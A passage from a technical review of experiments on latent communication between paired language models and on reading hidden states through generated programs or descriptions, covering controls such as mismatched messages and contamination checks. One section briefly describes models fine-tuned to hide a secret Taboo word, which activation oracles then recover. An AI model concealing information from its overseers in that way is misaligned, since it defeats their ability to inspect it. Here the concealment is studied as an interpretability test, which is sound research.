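Researchers had raised the same concern about MATH before. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a paper on checking each step of a model's solution, notes that people discuss the test problems on several websites and that some of these problems probably entered its models' training data. The researchers searched for copies using string matching, but might have missed reworded problems. They saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read, though they could not rule out subtler forms.

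They also observed that their models often solved certain problems in only a few percent of attempts, which makes it unlikely that those models had memorised the solutions. That argument does not help much here, because Qwen3-4B alone solves about four fifths of MATH, and the receiver needs only the numbers in the question, not a memorised solution.

The coupling's training data is a second possible source. NuminaMath-TIR consists of contest problems, and Li, Beeching and colleagues favoured those with integer answers, which all AIME problems have. They describe no step for removing problems that also appear in benchmarks. If the sequence problem is among the 72,441 examples, training would have rewarded the receiver for writing almost exactly this program. A text search for the problem's numbers would show whether it is there, but a reworded copy or one with different numbers would be harder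 to find.

To check the frozen weights separately, someone could give an unmodified Qwen3-4B the first words of the problem, up to the value 211, and see whether it continues with the other three values. If it does not, the receiver probably did not recall them from its original training when given only a faint signal.

In the arithmetic tests, smaller pairs transmitted random operands of up to 14 digits in total, so the channel could plausibly have carried all 21 digits of the sequence problem without the receiver relying on memory. Those results do not establish that it did so in this run. Changing 211 to 212 in the question would test this. The answer would still be 898, but the receiver would write 212 if it relied on the message and 211 if it relied on memory.

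### Which model did the reasoning?

In the factor problem, the program starts from the exponents 23 and 12, but the question does not give the number in that form. An invented example with the same exponents is $4 \cdot 8^7 \cdot 9^6$, which has to be rewritten as $2^{23} \cdot 3^{12}$ before anyone can count its factors. This conversion takes several steps. The 4 is $2^2$ and $8^7$ is $2^{21}$, so their product is $2^{23}$, and $9^6$ is $3^{12}$.

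The sender may have written out this simplification before the receiver began its program, since the training texts encourage that order. If so, the receiver got the hidden states of a line that already contained 23 and 12, and supplied the counting rule and the Python syntax itself.

Alternatively, the sender may have worked out the exponents in its hidden states without writing them down, or the receiver may have received the original expression and simplified it. The published traces do not cover the factor problem, so they do not show what the sender had written by the time the program started.

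The program for the sum of three terms gives better evidence about the division of labour. It contains the starting values, the rule and the positions from the original question, and Python computes the terms. A sender that had found the ten-term cycle could have reduced the task to 375 + 523, but apparently neither model needed this shortcut. The program for the greatest common divisor also generates the sequence directly.

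In both problems, the question gives the starting values, the rule to apply, and the terms to combine, so writing the loop takes some programming skill but hardly any mathematical reasoning. The prime problem also requires little reasoning, because the question states the operation and SymPy provides the list of primes. These programs are therefore good evidence that detailed content reached the receiver, provided that it did not come from memory, but weak evidence that the receiver reasoned about the problem.

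The cakewalk program is harder to interpret. The expression `1 + 139 - 1` looks assembled from separate facts, since a sender that had already reduced the puzzle to "139 modulo 11" would probably not have passed on the extra 1s. But the sender could also have written the longer expression in its rationale, and the receiver could have copied it.

For a twin pair with an identity interface, it may not be possible to attribute a simplification to one model alone, because it could begin in the sender's lower layers and end in the receiver's upper layers. If $2^{23} \cdot 3^{12}$ appears in the sender's written text before the program starts, the sender did that step. If it does not, a linear probe on the sender's states at the connected layer could test whether 23 and 12 were already available before the signal reached the receiver.

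### How often the receiver writes a correct program

Flamant and colleagues do not report how many of the receiver's Python programs were valid or correct, and this cannot be inferred from the MATH score. On arithmetic, the pair did so much better than the sender alone that the receiver's calls must have helped. On MATH, the single model did better than the pair, and the sender could have reached 62.5% through its own reasoning even if the receiver never wrote a useful program.

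The score is equally consistent with a receiver that nearly always writes the right program. A sender can score poorly with good programs if it ignores or misreads their results, as one did for a time in the multiplication training, and a capable sender can score well despite bad programs.

The six successful examples show that the receiver can write such programs, as the paper's abstract states, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The pair gave about 3,125 correct answers, and six is 0.2% of that. The examples would look the same if the receiver wrote such programs for most problems or for very few.

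The saved outputs of the MATH test would be enough for a better estimate. A script could count the problems for which the receiver wrote a program, the programs that ran without an error, and those that printed the reference answer. It could also count the programs that contain the numbers in the question, since the sequence problem shows that this is separate from printing the right result. The 127 wins would be a good place to start. A correct program in those runs would suggest that the tool made the difference, while runs without a program would mean that the sender found the answer by itself.

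Flamant and colleagues also report no Python test with a mismatched message, in which the receiver gets the hidden states of a different problem. Without such a test, the evidence linking the program to the message is that the numbers in the published examples are unlikely to have come from anywhere else. That is convincing for 569 and 2714, but less so for the numbers in a well-known contest problem.

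## Testing whether the receiver uses the message's content

Most researchers who link models publish only scores with and without the link, not the programs themselves. A higher score with the link does not show that the receiver used any information about the problem, because extra computation or almost any well-formed signal may put the receiver into a more useful state. In *LatComm*, for example, a trained message that was the same for every input produced most of the gain.

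To isolate the content, researchers replace the message, keep everything else about the receiver the same, and check how its output changes.

### Signalling and listening

The distinction behind these tests comes from work on small networks that learn to communicate while playing games. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separated two conditions. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what the receiver does. If $\pi(o, m)$ is the receiver's behaviour when it observes $o$ and gets message $m$, there must be at least one message for which

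$$\lVert \pi(o, m) - \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) \rVert > 0$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is a message of zeros.

A sender's messages can carry information about its actions even when the receiver doesn't use them. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on games in which both players see a table of payoffs, exchange symbols and then choose their actions. The payoffs changed every round. In the smallest games, the mutual information between a player's symbol and its next action was 0.202, so the players seemed to have learned to announce their moves. The researchers then trained other pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other player. Signalling could not help these players, but the mutual information was still 0.198.

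The correlation was an accident of the network design, in which the same hidden layers fed both the action and the symbol. When Lowe and colleagues gave each player a separate network for its symbols, the figure fell to 0.028. Changing a symbol made practically no difference to the other player's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

For hidden states, signalling is almost guaranteed, because different problems practically never produce the same states. What needs testing is whether the receiver listens.

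Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on the obvious test, which is to switch off the channel in a trained system, or fill it with zeros, and see whether the score drops. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so the score may drop even if the messages never contained anything useful.

### Replacement messages

A mismatched message, which the sender produces in the normal way but from a different problem, avoids this difficulty. If researchers shuffle the messages within a batch of problems, the receivers get the same messages as before, each paired with the wrong problem. No message is malformed or unusual, so any change in the score must come from the pairing.

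Other replacements test narrower questions. A zeroed message has the same size and position as the original, but all its numbers are zero. A random message has numbers with the same average and spread as the original. If a random message ruins the receiver's answers, the receiver is at least sensitive to what arrives through the channel. A self-generated message comes from the receiver running the sender's procedure on the problem, with the same amount of computation. If it works as well as the sender's message, the benefit came from extra work on the problem and did not require a second model.

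Let $U$ be the average score with the right message, a mismatched one or none. The effect of the channel then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{\left(U_{\text{mismatched}} - U_{\text{none}}\right)}_{\text{kept under a mismatched message}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left(U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{mismatched}}\right)}_{\text{due to the right content}}$$

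This is always true because $U_{\text{mismatched}}$ cancels out. It is useful because the two parts can have opposite signs and so offset each other in the total.

### LatentMAS when both models have the question

In 2026, two groups used mismatched messages to test LatentMAS, a training-free system introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). Several copies of one model work in turn, for example as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and each gets the question and its own instructions. All but the last reason without writing text. At each of up to 80 steps, a copy multiplies its top hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix that makes it resemble the vector of an input token, then uses the result as its next input. The next copy puts the previous copy's complete key-value cache, from every layer, in front of its own. The last copy writes the answer.

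Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than their comparison systems. They also prove that a copy of the model produces the same output from the cache as it would by processing the earlier copies' outputs itself. The proof covers what information is available to the receiver, but a receiver that has the question may need little else.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran LatentMAS with two sizes of Qwen3. For each problem they tried four mismatched messages of about the right length and averaged the results. The table gives the effects in percentage points. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500 of 500 problems from MATH.

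| Model and test | Problems | Runs | Total effect | Kept under a mismatched message | Due to the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
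| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, receiving a message lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about six points, but having the right message recovered about five of them, so the channel seemed to have almost no effect overall. On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when the message came from a different problem.

The samples are very small. With 60 problems and one run, a gain of 15 points is a net gain of nine problems. The 6.67-point gain due to the right content has a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 12.50. For Qwen3-8B on the same test, the interval includes zero.

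For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, self-generated messages did two points better than the sender's, a difference within the margin of error, so the receiver could probably have produced the helpful content itself. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message did ten points better than the self-generated one, with an interval from 2.5 to 20 points, but that difference is only four problems.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a much larger test of the same system, with 500 questions and five runs for each combination of model and task. MedQA is a set of medical exam questions. The scores are percentages:

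| Model and test | Right message | Mismatched | Zeroed | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

The right message and the mismatched one scored almost the same in every row. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Cheng and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the uncertainty around the measured difference fits inside a margin chosen in advance. They set the margin at 2.8 points, based on the average gain that LatentMAS's developers report over a version that communicates in text. All seven combinations of Qwen3 models and tasks passed the test, including two with Qwen3-14B. For Mistral-Nemo,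 a model from another company, the right message did no better than the mismatched one, but the data were too noisy to show that any difference was within the margin.

The largest effect of the right content was 1.5 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. With unrounded scores, the split is −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52. The signs match those in Zhang and Emu's result for that model and test, but the parts are much smaller. The two groups used different problems and settings, so the figures need not match exactly. However, the estimate from 2,500 answers is more reliable than the one from 300.

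On MedQA, the right message raised the score by 11 points over no message, and a mismatched one raised it by 10.6, so a large gain can occur without any transfer of content. Some of this gain came from formatting. The grading software could not read 554 of the 2,500 answers when the receiver had no message, compared with 34 when it had the right one. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right 82% of the time without a message and 76% with one. The unreadable answers may have been to harder questions, so this drop does not show that the message hurt the receiver's medical reasoning, but there is little reason to think that it helped.

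Random messages reduced the score to almost zero in every Qwen3 test. The receiver was therefore processing the messages, even in tests where it made no measurable difference which problem a message came from.

Neither group tested LatentMAS on writing code, where its developers report some of their largest gains, including 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python exercises. That is too few problems for the design Cheng and colleagues used.

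### Facts that only the sender has

A null result on ordinary questions may mean that the channel fails to transmit the content, or that the receiver doesn't need it. To tell these apart, Cheng and colleagues wrote questions that the receiver could not answer without information only the sender had. For each question, a program generated four facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", with both words newly invented so no model could have memorised them. The sender read the facts. The receiver got only a question that gave one of the signal words and asked which of four names, labelled A to D, went with it.

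As an extra control, the researchers gave the sender four irrelevant facts in the same format. The resulting message lacked the information needed for the answer but was otherwise like a normal message. They also gave the receiver the right facts as text to check that it could do the task.

They ran the same test on two other systems, KVComm and C2C. Like LatentMAS, KVComm passes on parts of the sender's key-value cache, but only from selected layers. It chooses them by combining the amount of attention each layer attracts with a preference for certain depths (*KVComm*, 2025). In this test it sent the cache from 11 of 36 layers. C2C (Cache-to-Cache), developed by Tianyu Fu and colleagues, can connect different models. Each layer of the sender's cache feeds the corresponding layer of the receiver's, and a small trained network blends the two (see the survey *Beyond tokens*, 2026). The C2C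 test connected Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, while the LatentMAS and KVComm tests used only Qwen3-8B.

The table shows the number of correct answers out of 500, as a range over three runs. Guessing among the four options would give about 125.

| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right message | 500 | 153–165 | 114–117 |
| Message with irrelevant facts | 117–126 | 106–127 | 99–113 |
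| Mismatched message | 53–60 | 111–117 | 104–126 |
| Zeroed message | 8–11 | 119–126 | 26–35 |
| Facts as text | 500 | 499 | 498–500 |

With LatentMAS, the receiver answered every question correctly in all three runs when it got the right message. With irrelevant facts, it did about as well as guessing. With a mismatched message, it scored well below that because it followed the wrong content, choosing the letter that was correct for the other question about 64% of the time. When the researchers put the facts into short prose paragraphs, the receiver again gave 500 correct answers with the right message, and 20 to 31 with irrelevant or mismatched ones.

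The same channel thus carried everything the receiver needed here, though it had made almost no difference on GSM8K. To confirm that the channel mattered because the receiver lacked the facts, Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver the facts as text along with a cache. It scored 500 whether the cache was the right one or a mismatched one.

These results are weaker evidence about the steps in which LatentMAS reasons without text, because the cache also includes entries for the sender's prompt. The four facts are written out in that prompt, so the receiver can attend to them almost as if it had read them. When the researchers kept only the entries from the reasoning steps, the score fell to about 3.5% for both right and mismatched messages. But the receiver gave no readable answer about four times out of five in that version, so it isn't a fair test of what the reasoning steps contain.

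KVComm transmitted some of the facts. In every run, it scored higher with the right message than with the mismatched one. The average difference was nine points, about a tenth of the difference for LatentMAS. That is small for a system whose developers report that it can match their upper bound on other tasks with a third of the communication. Cheng and colleagues also chose its layers using examples of the same task, which should have favoured it.

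The researchers found no transfer of the facts with C2C. The right message scored 2.0 and 0.6 points higher than the mismatched one in two runs and 1.8 points lower in the third. The zeroed message scored far lower than both, so the link was working and the receiver responded to it. Someone who compared only the right and zeroed messages would have found a gain of about 17 points and could have mistaken it for communication. The researchers tested only one released pair of models, which its developers had barely evaluated, so C2C may do better in other configurations.

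### Swapping one fact in the message

A mismatched message changes all of the content at once. A more exact test is to change one fact and check whether the answer changes to match, as Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) did in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills it in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. In their system, the sender compresses its hidden state during this process into four vectors of 128 numbers each. A small trained module feeds these vectors to the receiver, while both models stay frozen.

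The small version of the test used chains of two to four invented facts, some of which only the sender had. The receiver answered 72.9% of the questions correctly with the right message, 8.6% with none and 9.3% with a mismatched one. The researchers then changed a fact on the sender's side and left the receiver's text unchanged. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%. The second figure equals its accuracy with the original facts, so it used the new fact as well as the original.

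In a second task, with the larger model Dream-7B, one model was told which of ten codes to report and the other had the list of codes. The first had to send a request before the second could send back the right code. The pair always succeeded with the right messages and never with mismatched ones. When the researchers changed an entry in the list, the answer always changed to match.

Gazzaev and colleagues also used QASC, a set of science questions with eight possible answers, each of which depends on two facts. Each model got one of the two facts, and both got the question and the options. The receiver scored 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a mismatched one. The split is

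$$8.2 = -25.8 + 34.0$$

The score was 34 points higher with the correct message than with a mismatched one, but only 8.2 points higher than with no message. A mismatched message misleads the receiver, so the 34-point difference combines the benefit of correct information with the harm from false information. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by using irrelevant facts as a control.

It is also unclear what the QASC message contained. Training encouraged the sender's module to preserve the label of the correct option, and each mismatched message came from a question with a different correct label. The message could therefore have contained little more than the sender's choice among the eight options, without any of the science behind it. The substitution tests would help rule this out, but the researchers ran them only on the two synthetic tasks.

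The timing of the message also mattered. On QASC, a single message just before the answer gave 87.8%, seven points more than four rounds of messages. In the task with the ten codes, a single late message gave only 10.8%, because the second model received the request too late to look up the code.

### Applying the tests to Python programs

Gazzaev and colleagues propose code generation as the next setting for such tests, with the specification, source files and test results split among different models. The Python pair already has a split of this kind. It is an extreme form of the sender-private case, because its receiver has only its tool instructions, while the receiver in Cheng and colleagues' test had the question.

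A number in a program can therefore be evidence that the receiver used the message. One of the published programs writes out 2345 in base 6 and 41324 in base 5, digit by digit, and prints the difference between the two amounts (569 and 2714). Extra computation might help a receiver write better Python, but it could not supply those digits. Without the message, the receiver could have produced them only by chance or from memory. Chance is easy to rule out, since a receiver guessing one random two-digit number and one random three-digit number has one chance in 81,000 of getting both right.

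Memory is harder to rule out, and a mismatched message would not rule it out. A receiver that recalls a well-known problem's numbers from a slight hint will recall different numbers when it gets the hidden states of a different well-known problem. Its program will then change just as if it had read the numbers from the hidden states. Distinguishing recall from reading requires problems whose numbers have never been published.

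A complete mismatch is also less informative here than in LatentMAS. The receiver's tool instructions are the same for every problem, so a receiver that gets all of problem B's hidden states has no information about problem A and is doing a normal run on problem B. Much of the test therefore needs no new runs. Pairing each saved program with a different problem shows how often the numbers match by coincidence. Some will match, because small numbers such as 2 and 10 appear in many programs, but the correct pairings should match far more often.

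The sender's message can be replaced during a run with one from problem B while the sender keeps working on problem A. If the receiver uses the message's content, it should write a program for B and return B's result. The sender relies on the receiver if it then gives B's result as its answer to A, but it did not need the program if it still answers A correctly. This test would also show whether the programs contributed to the pair's MATH score.

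To find out whether the content crosses while the sender reads or while it reasons, researchers could open and close the link at different times. An experiment could combine these conditions as follows:

| Condition | Possible result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random numbers in familiar problems | The program contains the new numbers | The channel carried them |
| | The program contains the published numbers | The receiver recognised the problem and recalled them |
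| | The program has the right method and wrong numbers | The channel carried the type of problem only |
| Hidden states from a mismatched problem, while the sender continues with its own | The program fits the other problem | The receiver uses the content of the message |
| | The program fits neither problem | The receiver responds only to the presence of a signal |
| Link cut when the problem ends | The program is still correct | The states from reading the problem are enough |
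| | The numbers are right and the method is wrong | The method comes from the sender's reasoning |
| Link open only during the sender's reasoning | The program is still correct | The receiver can work from the reasoning alone |
| | Numbers that the sender did not repeat are missing | Those numbers normally cross while the sender reads |

For Tim's cakewalk, the new numbers might be a circle of 17 steps and a walk of 223, which would end on step 2. A receiver that wrote 11 and 139 would be relying on memory.

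One existing trace suggests that numbers reach the receiver early. Flamant and colleagues recorded it from a calculator pair on a word problem about prices. The signal to the receiver was strong when each dollar amount first appeared. When the sender came back to the amounts later, the signal was strong on words such as "sum" and "total" but not on the amounts themselves. If the Python pair works the same way, cutting the link at the end of the problem should remove more of the method than of the numbers.

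The last condition does not fully remove the problem, because attention lets the sender's later hidden states contain information from the question even if the sender never repeats it. A correct program would therefore need to be compared with the sender's text. If the program contains a number that the sender has not repeated, that number came from the hidden states of other words.

Closing the link can also make the pair fail for reasons unrelated to content, a problem Lowe and colleagues identified. The receiver learned when to start a program from a signal that arrives during the reasoning, so without that signal it may write nothing. To prevent this, the researchers could insert the opening marker of a code block into the receiver's text at the same point in every condition. They could also train the pair with the link closed for part of each run. When Flamant and colleagues did this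 for calculator calls, pairs trained this way from the start reached only 75.7%, well below pairs that had first trained normally. If a pair without such training still writes correct programs when the link is closed, that is already good evidence that the receiver doesn't need the message's content. If it fails, the training is needed before anyone can attribute the failure to missing content.

Every condition should score the program, not the sender's answer. A script can check whether the code contains the question's numbers and whether it still gives the correct result when those numbers change. The second check would catch the flawed formula in the cakewalk program, but it requires problems in which every number affects the answer, unlike the sequence problem.

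A few hundred problems would be enough if the effects are as large as in the sender-private tests. Differences between training runs are the greater source of uncertainty, so testing several separately trained Python pairs would be more useful than testing one pair on several thousand problems.

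## What the generated output shows about a model's internals

If the generated program changes to match the message, researchers can use the receiver to study the sender's internals. They have built receivers for this purpose since 2024. Most of these receivers write sentences instead of code, but the disputes about how far to trust the sentences also apply to programs.

### Receivers that describe hidden states in words

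Patchscopes, a method from 2024, needs no training if the sender and receiver are copies of one model. It inserts the hidden state of the sender's last token into a second run, where the receiver completes a prompt that asks for some property, such as "The name of the city is". Chen and colleagues built their readiness test for Python results on this method. Patchscopes results are usually scored generously, since experimenters insert the state at each layer of the receiver in turn and count a success if any of the answers is right (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*).

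LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the receiver. Alexander Pan and colleagues collected hidden states from conversations in which the sender was given known instructions, such as "Talk like a pirate." They fine-tuned a copy of the sender to answer questions about those states, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made this training much broader. An activation oracle gets a prompt with one placeholder token for each hidden state, followed by a question. After the second layer, the sender's state $v_i$ enters at its placeholder, whose own state is $h_i$:

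$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ and adds the two without a gate. The training set had about a million examples, which included the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the tokens whose states it receives.

The researchers tested their oracles on twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to give hints for a secret word, as in the game Taboo, without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But oracles also tend to answer when they have little information. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem with better training questions and hidden states from several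 layers. They also asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. On Taboo words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the newest of these methods, learn without any questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. One receives a hidden state $h$ and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original state. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

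$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always predicting the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of texts, and later reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Other papers measure reconstruction by cosine similarity, which can look high for the wrong reason, because hidden states share a large common component. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* corrects for this by subtracting the similarity between reconstructions and mismatched states:

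$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

If mismatched pairs already reach 0.90, a similarity of 0.97 becomes 0.70 on the corrected scale of *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026).

A description can score well overall and still contain false sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the text the sender had read, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that unsupported details increase with training, even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting the sender's behaviour. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this difference too noisy to check single claims reliably.

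### What a program adds as a readout

Scoring a description takes judgement. To count false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the claims and compare them with the text, but it made some mistakes. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. That claim is false but close to the topic, and a description full of such claims is not clearly right or wrong.

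Rewarding accuracy can make descriptions vaguer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they did it only for the last 50 training iterations.

A program avoids much of this, because it has to contain definite numbers and operations, which a script can check without a judge.

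The drawback is that the output covers only what a solution needs, because the receiver in the Python experiment learned to write solutions. NLAs can reveal things that nobody asked about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Those descriptions, which a receiver that writes only programs could not have produced, led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

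A program's correctness doesn't show whether it accurately reflects the sender's hidden states. Suppose the sender wrongly represents Tim's 139 steps as 193. If the receiver writes 193, the program gives the wrong answer to the problem but describes the sender accurately. If the receiver writes 139 because it memorized the puzzle, the program is correct but misrepresents the sender.

The sender's mistakes are therefore especially informative. If the receiver reproduces an unusual mistake, it probably didn't get it from the problem's wording or a memorized solution. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test for descriptions, using inputs on which the sender and receiver would give different answers on their own. If the sender's hidden states move the receiver towards the sender's answer, the receiver is probably reading them.

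Another drawback of using the Python pair to study a model's internals is that the adapters and the return connection change the sender, whereas an activation oracle does not. To read an ordinary Qwen3-4B this way, researchers would have to remove the sender's adapters, close the return connection and train only the receiver's side.

### The receiver's own knowledge

Li and colleagues asked whether descriptions of hidden states contain privileged information, meaning information that someone could get from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They first repeated a common test with six types of fact, such as the currency of a country. The sender read a text that mentioned the country, and the receiver had to name the currency from the sender's hidden states. For comparison, they gave the same model the text and no hidden states:

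| What the receiver used | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | 64% | 68% |
| Hidden states, after LatentQA training | 64% | 61% |
| Hidden states, with Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Hidden states gave no advantage on average. A receiver could pass this test by recovering the country's name from the states and supplying the currency from its own memory. To check whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The Llama matched or beat the LatentQA receiver on four of the six types of fact and scored about eight points lower on the other two.

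The next experiment used facts that only the sender could have. The sender was fine-tuned on biographies of invented people, with invented favourite foods, sports and so on, and then given prompts that contained a person's name. Neither Patchscopes nor LatentQA recovered a single attribute. Another version used real attributes, shuffled so that they no longer fitted the origin of each name. The LatentQA receiver's answers matched the unshuffled attributes better than the shuffled ones the sender had learned.

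The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the receiver had learned the biographies and the sender had not. A receiver that only reported the sender's states should have failed, but scores ranged from 12% to 50%. Some of this may be guessing, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets many attempts. Even so, the receiver may be adding its own knowledge, as with the contest questions in the Python experiment, where a name or a few digits may be enough for it to recall the rest.

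Karvonen and colleagues replied by running their own version of the test, since the original data were not public. Their oracles had trained only on hidden states from the original models, so they could not have learned the new biographies. On open models, an untrained receiver was about 5% accurate and an oracle with the full training about 14%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. These scores are low, but the best achievable score may be low too, because the fine-tuned models may not have firmly represented the facts. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

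The Taboo result is further evidence that the receiver does more than reconstruct the sender's prompt, since the receiver finds a secret word that does not appear in that prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing compared an NLA's descriptions with the original text more directly. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or the NLA's descriptions of four to eight hidden states from that text, and asked the model to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of each question.

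This is evidence against the receiver just reconstructing the text, because Qwen3-8B does worse when given the real text. But the text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the descriptions made the information usable for a weaker model. Some of the improvement may also come from the NLA's training, which could have made its receiver better at inferring such traits from any text. Giving the same trained receiver the text would help test this.

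### What the receiver learns in training

A receiver can also learn its task instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Chen and colleagues note this familiar problem with probes, where a high score can partly reflect the probe's own capacity to learn.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose a probe predicts from a word's hidden state whether it is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, the experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, for example 3 for "dog" and 7 for "run", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The hidden states have no reason to contain the random labels, so the probe can do well only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

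$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control has a selectivity of two percentage points. Its 97% would be weak evidence that the states represent parts of speech, since a probe can score nearly as well by recognizing words and memorizing their labels.

A control task for the calculator pair could reassign the operations, so that "sum" always means subtraction and "product" always means division. If a pair learned this mapping as quickly as the normal one, a correct operator in its calls would show only that the receiver can distinguish which word was in the sender's input, because the link from word to operator could have come entirely from training.

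During training, the interface can learn to copy digits, but it cannot learn which operands to write, because the experimenter draws them at random afterwards.

### Information that must have been present

The inference from output to information is therefore sound when the receiver could not have guessed or remembered the content. In the multiplication experiment by Flamant and colleagues, both operands came at random from the range 1 to 10 million, which gives $N = 10^{14}$ possible pairs. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets a minimum for how much information the message contained about the pair if the receiver wrote it correctly with probability $p$:

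$$I \ge \log_2 N - H_2(p) - (1-p)\log_2(N-1)$$

$H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the receiver is right. The pairs answered 99.9% of the problems correctly. If the receiver also wrote both operands correctly 99.9% of the time, the minimum is about 46.4 of the operands' 46.5 bits.

One of the two interfaces in that experiment used learned translation and no adapters, so the sender kept its original weights. In that case, at least, the information was present without any change to the sender's layers. For the Python pair, we can infer only that the information was present in the sender with its adapters.

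Problem-specific information in a model's hidden states may not come from reasoning, since the operands are in the problem's text. The generated code is also weaker evidence that the hidden states contained this information when the problem is from a published contest, because the receiver's training data may have included it.

Hidden states may contain information that the receiver leaves out, so an omission doesn't show that the information is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. The logic-puzzle receiver often got names wrong even though the sender's states probably contained them. Likewise, the interface or the receiver could cause an incorrect or missing number in a program.

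### Information the sender itself uses

A program can include a number that is present in the sender's states but that the sender doesn't use to produce its own answer. Chen and colleagues found that a probe could extract the result of a short program many layers before the model's own layers could use it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about NLAs, where a successful reconstruction shows that the description has enough information to recreate the state, but not that it describes what the state does.

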